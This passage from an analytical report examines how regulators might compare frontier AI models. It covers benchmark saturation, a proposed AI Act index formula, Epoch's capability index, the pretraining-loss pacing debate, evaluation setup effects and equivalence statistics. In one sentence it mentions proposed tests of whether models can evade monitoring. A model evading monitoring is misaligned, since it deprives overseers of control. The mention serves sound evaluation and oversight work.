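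The saturation index depends heavily on how it estimates noise. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the noise estimate uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 94% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. The index is about 0.93, which is classed as very high saturation. With the full 500 questions in the formula, it is about 0.21, which is classed as low. Using the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks produced a similar ranking, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. A regulator could use the index to decide which benchmarks to review first, but shouldn't retire one based on the index alone.

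The index can also be high when all the top models do badly, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A better generation of models may make such a benchmark useful again, but until then, similar low scores are no better evidence of parity than similar scores near 100%.

Harder agent tasks have only delayed the point at which benchmarks become too easy to compare the strongest models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, because too few tasks were hard enough to show where the model would start to fail. If a second model had the same estimate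 and interval, a regulator could not tell from these results whether the two were equal or one could handle tasks several times longer.

Adding longer tasks would help, but it is slow and expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models may improve considerably before the results are ready. A parity rule therefore needs a third outcome besides pass and fail. When both models are near the top of the scale, the evaluator should report that the test couldn't separate them, and the party with the burden of proof shouldn't be able to treat that result as a tie.

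## Combining many scores into one measure of capability

When an evaluator runs several benchmarks, the candidate model usually scores higher on some and the reference model on others. A regulator needs a way to combine these scores into a single answer. The formula that Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren proposed to the Joint Research Centre merges them into one number, so a strong result on one benchmark can make up for a weak result on another. The EU's code of practice instead requires each of the candidate's scores to be lower than or equal to the reference model's. The two rules can give opposite results for the same pair of models.

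### A formula for the AI Act

Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted a practical way to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Their method has five steps:

1. Make a table of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. A result of +1 then means one unit of spread above the average model, whichever test it comes from.
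3. Find the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
4. Use those weights to calculate a score for each model.
5. Pick a reference model on the border of the regulated class. Its score becomes the threshold.

The means, spreads and weights stay fixed once the table is complete, so steps 2 to 4 reduce to one line of arithmetic. With four benchmarks and 33 models, the result was:

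Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, L its score on MATH-level-5 and H its score on HumanEval.

GPT-4o, the reference model, scores 0.99. Under the proposal, a candidate model has high-impact capabilities if and only if it scores at least that high.

The benchmark scores must be entered as fractions between 0 and 1, as in Annex 1, where GPT-4o's 73.5% on MMLU-Pro appears as 0.735. A provider who entered percentages would get a total in the hundreds for almost any model. Because the printed coefficients are rounded, GPT-4o, the reference model, gets 0.98 and falls just short of its own threshold. A regulator would have to publish the coefficients to more digits or recalculate the threshold with the rounded formula.

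Here is the calculation for an invented candidate, first with 50% on GPQA-diamond and then with 40%:

| Benchmark | Coefficient | Score | Contribution | Contribution with GPQA-diamond at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.820 | 1.820 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.635 | 1.308 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 1.265 | 1.265 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.782 | 1.782 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | −5.250 |
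| Total | | | 1.25 | 0.93 |

The candidate is above the threshold in the first case and below it in the second, although only one of its four scores, GPQA-diamond, differs. The result changes at about 42% on that test, which has 198 questions, so the drop from 50% to 40% is about 20 fewer correct answers. In the second case, raising the candidate's HumanEval score from 90% to a little over 93% would put it back above the threshold, even though that benchmark may be saturated.

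The principal component gives the four tests nearly equal weight, with shares between 0.233 and 0.264. The coefficients differ mainly because of the division by spread. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because its scores were closest together, not because anyone decided that science questions matter most. Each point on it therefore counts for more than a point on the other tests.

The coefficients depend on which models are in the table and on whether their scores are right, and some of the scores in the trial were clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed with 73.3% on the hardest maths problems, higher than OpenAI's o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The maths figure is almost certainly an error, or one of the missing entries that Hobbhahn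 and colleagues filled in by estimation. They describe the trial as a proof of concept with many known failures, so these coefficients are not suitable for use in a regulation.

The score also leaves out nearly a third of the variation between models, because it uses only the first component, which explained 69% of the variation in the trial. The second component explained 18% and the third 6%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, close to a plain average of the four scores. GPT-4o gets 63.8% on it. The invented candidate gets 66.3% in the first case and 63.75% in the second, so the verdicts stay the same, though the second is nearly a tie. They think the simpler version loses very little accuracy. It looks like the better choice for a legal rule, because anyone can check an average, and its weights don't change when somebody adds models to a table.

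### Skipping the expensive tests

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so the proposal includes a tiered procedure with illustrative cut-offs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is out of the class and needs no more tests. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%. The models that remain take the other benchmarks, including the costly agent tasks, and the evaluator then calculates their overall scores.

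These cut-offs save money, but they can also change which models are exempt. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 80% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would have an overall score of 2.10, far above GPT-4o's, but it would be exempt after the first test. Exempting a model with a high average because of a single weakness undermines the reason for using an average. A regulator could fix this by setting the cut-offs so low that no model near the threshold could fail them. The middle step also doesn't specify whether a model is exempt if it misses either of its two cut-offs or only if it misses both.

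Choosing the reference model is a legal and political decision, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the enforcement authority. They used GPT-4o for a trial dated February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They would update the threshold every six months, placing it between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. This is a bit circular, since someone has to know which models are the most advanced before setting the threshold. The threshold would still help classify new models, and it would work best where the ranking has a wide gap.

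### How stable the ranking is near the threshold

Annex 2 of the proposal tests what happens to the ranking when the data change. Hobbhahn and colleagues compared the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair switches. There are 528 possible pairs among 33 models, so it is easy to turn tau back into a count:

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch order, out of 528 |
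|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points in every score | 0.966 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Remove one benchmark | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Remove two benchmarks | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

Removing models made even less difference. With ten models removed at random, tau averaged 0.993, and it was still 0.81 when only three models were left. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes.

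That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but most of those 528 pairs are far apart, and no sensible method would reverse them. A parity test is about models near the threshold. In the trial, the model just below GPT-4o was Mistral Large, with an overall score of 0.942 against 0.993:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 69.7% | +0.099 |
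| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 41.9% | +0.065 |
| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% | 55.6% | −0.184 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 86.6% | +0.071 |
| Total | | | +0.051 |

GPT-4o scores higher on three tests, and Mistral Large scores much higher on one. If an evaluator removed any one of those three tests and left the other coefficients unchanged, Mistral Large would come out ahead. It would also come out ahead about 39% of the time with noise of 2.5 points on each score, the mildest level in the annex. So the overall ranking is stable, but the result for Mistral Large is close to chance.

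### Item response theory

The formula also needs all four scores for every model, but developers often publish results on different tests. A regulator who replaces a saturated benchmark also has to build a new scale. Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers in different years, and many use item response theory to solve it.

In a common version of the theory, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

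P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's slope, which measures how sharply it separates more able people from less able ones. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve as ability increases.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same curve for AI models. They replaced the person with a model, the question with a whole benchmark, and the chance of a correct answer with the model's score:

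score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with capability and difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
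|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, both belong at about 150 on the index, although they have no test in common. This comparison is valid only if the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes are right, and those estimates come from other models that have taken both tests. In practice, neither of these models would have received an index score, because Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

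To fit the index, a computer starts with rough guesses for every capability, difficulty and slope, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so more than 80% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

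The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *FAQ*. The scale has no maximum. It also has no meaningful zero, so a model at 156 is 26 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not 20% more capable.

There is some evidence that the index measures more than performance on the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues used part of METR's data to relate the index to models' time horizons, meaning how long a task they can complete, then tested the relation on the remaining models. It explained 85% of the variation in time horizon on a logarithmic scale, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark, explained even more, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured time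 horizon.

### What the index leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models again stood out, scoring better on coding and worse on images than the index predicted, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score even if it is very good in its own field. This would matter a great deal if a regulator used the index to grant exemptions.

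The index also isn't full item response theory, because it uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The choice of benchmarks therefore implicitly weights what the index measures. Ho and colleagues suspect their selection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

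Another weakness is that many of the scores come from outside sources, which don't always test models with the same prompts and tools. The index is a good way to follow the frontier and to find a plausible reference model. For a formal test of two models, an evaluator should run both on the same benchmarks, because relying on estimates of benchmark difficulty adds an unnecessary source of error.

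### Intervals and months of progress

A difference of two index points means little without a measure of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues originally shifted the estimates until the fit became 5% worse and used the size of the shift as an error bar. This error bar measures sensitivity more than probability. The current index instead uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch AI reports the mean with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions are right.

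The intervals can be wide. In a late-2025 table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which predates the Bayesian version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. The interval for Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model, ran from 139.5 to 152.5, so it could be level with the original DeepSeek-R1, level with GPT-5.2, or anywhere in between.

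Index points are easier to interpret when converted into months of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans about six months of progress, and the one for Qwen3-Max spans about eleven. A legal margin of 3 points would equal about two and a half months.

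By the same conversion, a threshold that changes every six months could fall 7 points behind the frontier between updates. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. A regulator's threshold could easily be three or four leaders out of date by the end of each six-month period.

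Two models may differ in capability even when their intervals overlap, and an evaluator may be able to tell them apart because part of the uncertainty is shared. If Epoch AI has overestimated the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both capability estimates will be too high, and the error will partly cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives direct comparison of models as one reason for the change. The evaluator can look at the plausible values for the difference and check how often the candidate is ahead.

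Capability estimates become less precise as a benchmark saturates. The S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and almost flat near 100%, so a small change in a very high score implies a large change in capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of the hardest part of FrontierMath, in which a score of 50% gives a capability estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. These figures depend on simplified assumptions, but the loss of precision follows from the shape of the curve.

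The curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score, taken literally, would imply unlimited capability. One solution is to replace it with a slightly lower score, but the capability estimate then depends on which score is chosen. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies a capability about 11 points higher than a score of 99% does. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises this problem for the current index. Other benchmarks will dilute the effect, but a regulator shouldn't let a case depend on the choice of replacement score.

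None of these intervals covers mistakes in the scores themselves, such as those from a model that saw the questions in advance.

### Anthropic's index and the argument over pretraining loss

Anthropic has an internal version of the index, sometimes called AECI. It combines internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Private tests can help because external benchmarks saturate quickly and other developers can't train on tests they have never seen, but nobody outside the company can recalculate a score that depends on them.

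The index became part of a public argument in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. Loss is an appealing measure of parity because it needs no exam questions and doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does.

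Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and the last column below adds Epoch AI's own estimates from late 2025:

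| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 to 129.8, depending on the version |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, which is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have almost equal loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

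The two indexes agree to within about three points for these models. Their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right, because Anthropic's version uses Epoch AI's method and probably much of the same data.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures it on its own text and in its own units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. Companies that cooperate can compare their base models directly. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split into tokens the same way, and got 0.819. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Microsoft's conclusion that this is close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This comparison doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining.

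Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could game the measure by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text poorly, so its high loss would make it seem less capable than it is.

Kaplan's alternative includes capability benchmarks, such as the ECI, that companies run after all training is complete. It also includes direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and companies would wait before using a frontier model to develop its successor. These measures are sensible for slowing development, but they don't provide a parity test. Only the ECI compares general capability, and it would still need a reference model, a margin and an agreed set of benchmarks.

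Outside auditors would help with an index that relies on private tests, although the public may not learn much from their audits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A regulator that wanted to use an internal index would need its own access to the scores.

### Averages and all-scores rules

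The way a rule combines scores can change the outcome of a comparison. With Mistral Large as the candidate and GPT-4o as the reference model, the Joint Research Centre formula puts the candidate below the reference, at 0.942 against 0.993. But the candidate fails the all-scores rule in the code of practice because it is 8 points ahead on MATH-level-5, which is clearly more than a negligible margin of error. The code also calls for tests specific to each risk, but one clear failure is enough to rule the candidate out.

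The same disagreement appears with newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index covering only software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164. An average would support the claim that Fable is no more capable than Astra, but a rule requiring this to hold on every score would not.

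The all-scores rule is the better fit for a not-above claim that earns an exemption. The exemption means less outside testing, and a model that is weaker on average can still be more dangerous if it is better at one thing that matters. For example, poor knowledge of history doesn't make a model less useful to a hacker. The rule still needs some allowance for random error.

When the claim is that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models, it would be a mistake to require it to match them on every test. Under that rule, Fable would be exempt from the strict duties because it trails in mathematics, and Astra would be exempt because it trails in software engineering, though both are obviously frontier models. An average or an index better suits the AI Act's "match or exceed" test, at least as the European Commission interprets it, since a model only has to be amongst the most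 advanced. A regulator could still make separate provision for a model that is far ahead in one dangerous field, and the Commission could use its power to designate models to do this.

Two models should count as equivalent only if their scores differ little both overall and on each test, whichever model scores higher. GPT-4o and Mistral Large would probably meet the overall condition, but their gap in mathematics is too large to treat them as equivalent.

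The two rules also create different incentives for a company choosing its benchmarks. Under an all-scores rule, each extra test can only make an exemption harder to get, so the company has a reason to run as few as it can. Under an average, it gains by adding tests on which its model is weak. The regulator should therefore set the list of tests before anyone sees the scores.

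## Running both models alike and testing whether they are equivalent

Even when the list of tests is fixed in advance, a model doesn't have one true score on any of them. Its score depends on the prompt, the tools, how long it can work on each task, which company's servers it runs on, and luck. An evaluator therefore has to run both models under comparable conditions and then work out how large a gap could arise by chance.

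### How much the conditions matter

Setup has a fairly small effect on scores in simple exam-style tests. In a trial described in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-diamond under different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). The test has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much across runs with the same setup.

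Scores on agent tests depend far more on the setup. An agent runs on software called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An evaluator who used a different scaffold for each model could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Hosting can also distort the result. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that some of these cut answers short or returned errors. One host never received the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving new models than established ones. This can bias a parity test against the candidate, which is usually the newer model, because hosting faults make it look weaker.

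Another condition is how much computing the model can use during the test, usually counted in tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, up to 999 times per attempt. The average gains, in percentage points, were very uneven:

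| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
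| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The scoring of repeated submissions was lenient, since a model got credit for its best answer even if it later replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Two evaluators using the same questions and budget could therefore get very different scores if only one of them gave the model this feedback.

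A parity test depends only on the gap between the models' scores, so a condition that raises both equally doesn't affect the result. A larger token budget does affect it, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of McFadyen's team work, gives estimates for cybersecurity tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. A small budget can therefore make a new model look level with its predecessor when it is well ahead, which is the result a company seeking an exemption would want.

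Changing the benchmark can distort a comparison less, provided both models are tested on the same version. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. However, an evaluator who compared one model's score on the corrected version with another's on the faulty version could find a 12-point gap even if the models were identical.

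Both models should also run on the same hardware configuration. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration can shift coding scores by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the leading models. The Terminal-Bench team now runs each task with far more time, processing power and memory than it should need, then sets limits that don't affect the score.

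The evaluator also has to record which version of each model was tested. The European Commission's code of practice treats each version as a separate model in these comparisons, so a score from one version doesn't automatically carry over to another. If safeguards make the candidate refuse ten hacking tasks that the reference model completes, the candidate will score lower, though it may be no worse at hacking. The code requires companies to give their testers enough support to find refusals and software bugs that artificially lower a score.

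### Identical settings or each model's best

An evaluator can make a comparison fair either by giving both models identical prompts, tools and budgets or by looking for the settings that suit each model best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, allows either approach, depending on the purpose. With both approaches, the scoring rules and the grader, including any AI model that marks the answers, should always be the same for both models, since grading one model more leniently could create a gap by itself.

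The main mistake to avoid when testing a not-above claim is underrating the candidate. Suppose a company spent a year refining its prompts and scaffold for its last model. If it tests the new model with the same setup, the new model may do badly and appear no more capable, even though the settings are identical. Each model should therefore run at its best settings, and the evaluator should put at least as much effort into finding the candidate's as the reference's.

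The same applies when a provider argues that its model falls short of the "most advanced" ones under the AI Act. Developers mostly publish scores that their leading models achieved under favorable conditions, so a provider's model tested with plain settings would look weaker by comparison than it is.

Identical settings make more sense for an equivalence claim about two closely related models, such as a model and its compressed version. Customers will probably swap one for the other without changing anything else, so the evaluator should also keep everything else the same. If there is enough money to test both ways, a regulator could accept a claim that one model is no more capable than another only if it holds both under identical settings and under each model's best settings.

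Hobbhahn and colleagues propose an AI Act test that uses the same settings for both models. Each model gets no worked examples, reasons step by step before answering and runs at a temperature of 1. The evaluator runs MMLU-Pro once and the other three question sets three times, then averages the results. For agent tests, the scaffold must include at least a command line, a way to run Python code and a tool for editing files.

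The protocol allows a fairly basic scaffold because its purpose is to measure relative differences between models, not the most each can do. But the SWE-bench results suggest that a better scaffold helps some models more than others, so a basic one may distort those differences. The protocol also sets no token budget, although the paper's own trial badly underrated DeepSeek-R1 because the model ran out of tokens. If the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's score counts. This is a useful protection, but only if the regulator repeats the test.

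The code of practice is closer to the best-settings approach. The European Commission expects companies to adjust the prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget, and to train the model further where that helps. They must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant criminals or other attackers could, and at least match the tools and software that customers are likely to use with it. Their reports to the AI Office must explain how they did this and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

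State-of-the-art methods in 2026 are better than those in 2025, so a company should rerun its old reference model with current methods instead of reusing the old score. This may raise the reference score and make the exemption easier to get, which is fair because attackers can also use the new methods on the old model. But if the old model does far better than its original assessment assumed, the company should also ask whether that model is still a safe reference.

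### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show parity

After running both models, the evaluator has to interpret the difference between their scores. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the basic method for language models, which is to treat benchmark scores as noisy estimates and compare the two models question by question.

Let b be the number of questions that only the candidate gets right and c the number that only the reference model gets right, out of n questions. Then:

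- Estimated difference: d = (b − c) / n
- Disagreement rate: p = (b + c) / n
- Standard error of the difference: SE = √((p − d²) / n)

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. Suppose two models are equally capable, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 / 198), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 3.2, or about 6 points, in each direction. Even if the models got the same score, the data would be compatible with either one being up to about 6 points better.

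An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. A result that isn't significant means only that the test failed to find a difference. Suppose the candidate is in fact 4 points better. With 198 questions and 20% disagreement, the test would miss the difference about three times in four. With a 50-task benchmark, it would miss it about nine times in ten.

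If a rule accepted "no significant difference" as parity, a company that wanted an exemption could use so few questions that almost any two models would pass. The code of practice allows for "a negligible margin of error", and it makes more sense to read "negligible" as a limit on how uncertain the result can be. A company might instead take the phrase to mean that any gap inside the error bar counts as a tie, which could excuse a gap of 12 points on a 50-task test.

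### Equivalence tests

Drug regulators solved the problem of testing for equivalence decades ago. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about the same dose as the original. Volunteers typically take both products at different times, and researchers measure the total amount that reaches the blood and the peak concentration. Under the usual standard, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products must lie entirely between 80% and 125% on both measures. A small study tends to fail because its interval is wide, so the manufacturer has a reason to collect more data, whereas a "no significant difference" rule would reward collecting less.

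The method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. It starts by assuming that the two products differ by at least the margin, and the data have to contradict that. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, this "shifts the burden of proof". For AI models with a margin of m, the evaluator runs two tests:

- To rule out that the candidate is worse by m or more: (d + m) / SE > 1.645
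- To rule out that the candidate is better by m or more: (m − d) / SE > 1.645

The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. Each test has a 5% error rate, and *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) notes that requiring both to succeed at that rate is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie within the margin. The overall error rate stays at 5% because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

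A one-sided claim needs only one of these tests. The test of whether one model is at least as capable as another is what drug researchers call a non-inferiority test, and the test of whether it is no more capable is the same test in the opposite direction.

| What the evidence must show | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| The models are equivalent | d − 1.645 SE > −m and d + 1.645 SE < m |
| The candidate is at most m better | d + 1.645 SE < m |
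| The candidate is at least m worse | d + 1.645 SE < −m |
| The candidate is at most m worse | d − 1.645 SE > −m |

Suppose the candidate gets 139 of the 198 questions right and the reference model gets 142. Only the candidate is right on 18 questions, and only the reference model is right on 21. The difference is −1.5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2, so the 90% interval runs from −6.7 to 3.7. The candidate passes a not-above test with a margin of 5 points but fails one with a margin of 2, even though it scored lower than the reference model, because the interval extends up to 3.7. It also fails an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, because the interval extends down to −6.7.

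This test could reconcile the code's two allowances, one of which makes equivalence easier to show and the other harder. The "negligible" difference could be m, and the "sufficiently wide safety margin" could be the 1.645 standard errors that the evaluator adds to the candidate's lead. This interpretation isn't in the code, but under it two honest companies with the same data would reach the same answer.

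### How many questions a test needs

When two models are truly equal, the number of questions for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p / m²

With 20% disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 4,300 questions, and within 5 points about 690. A one-sided test needs fewer questions, about 3,100 for a 2-point margin and about 500 for a 5-point margin, because 0.842 replaces 1.282 in the formula. An evaluator who used the one-sided question count for an equivalence test would have only a 60% chance of passing two equal models.

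Most of the benchmarks in the proposed AI Act basket are too small for a tight margin:

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | 95% interval for the difference | Smallest margin with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 50 | ±12.4 points | 18.5 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±6.8 points | 10.2 points |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | ±6.2 points | 9.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, full | 500 | ±3.9 points | 5.9 points |
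| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | ±2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | ±0.8 points | 1.2 points |

These figures assume that each model is run once and that the two are equally accurate but disagree on 20% of items. On GPQA-diamond, two models with the same score would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, because the 90% interval for their difference extends 5.2 points each way. The 50-task subset saves money, but it can't support any claim of parity that should matter to a regulator.

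Comparing the two models' answers question by question reduces the number of questions needed to test equivalence. If both models score 80%, a 2-point margin requires about 4,300 questions with this method, compared with 6,900 if the evaluator treats the two runs as unrelated. The evaluator therefore needs individual results for both models, not just a published average for the reference model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) bases its method on such comparisons because a compressed model usually makes many of the same mistakes as the original.

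It also points out that the required number of questions grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. If the candidate is really 1 point better and the margin is 2 points, an equivalence test needs about 12,400 questions. A provider whose model is near the margin may not be able to prove equivalence at any reasonable cost.

Two models may rarely disagree because the benchmark is saturated, meaning it is too easy to tell them apart. If both score 97%, they can disagree on at most 6% of the questions, so fewer than 1,300 questions are enough to test for equivalence within a 2-point margin. The models can then pass the test even if their capabilities differ, so an evaluator has to rule out saturation before running it.

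Tuning the settings also uses up questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators not to tune prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of a benchmark for that score. For GPQA-diamond, this would leave only 40 to 59 questions and give an interval of at least ±11 points. For a parity test, it would be better to tune on a separate set of similar questions and keep the whole benchmark for the comparison.

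The problem gets worse if the candidate has to pass on every benchmark. If errors are independent and the rule allows no margin, two equal models pass a set of ten benchmarks only about once in 1,000 tries. If each benchmark has 198 questions and the rule allows the candidate's observed score to be up to 2 points higher on each, the chance of passing all ten rises to only about 5%. A 5-point margin raises it to about 55%, but then the rule takes no account of uncertainty.

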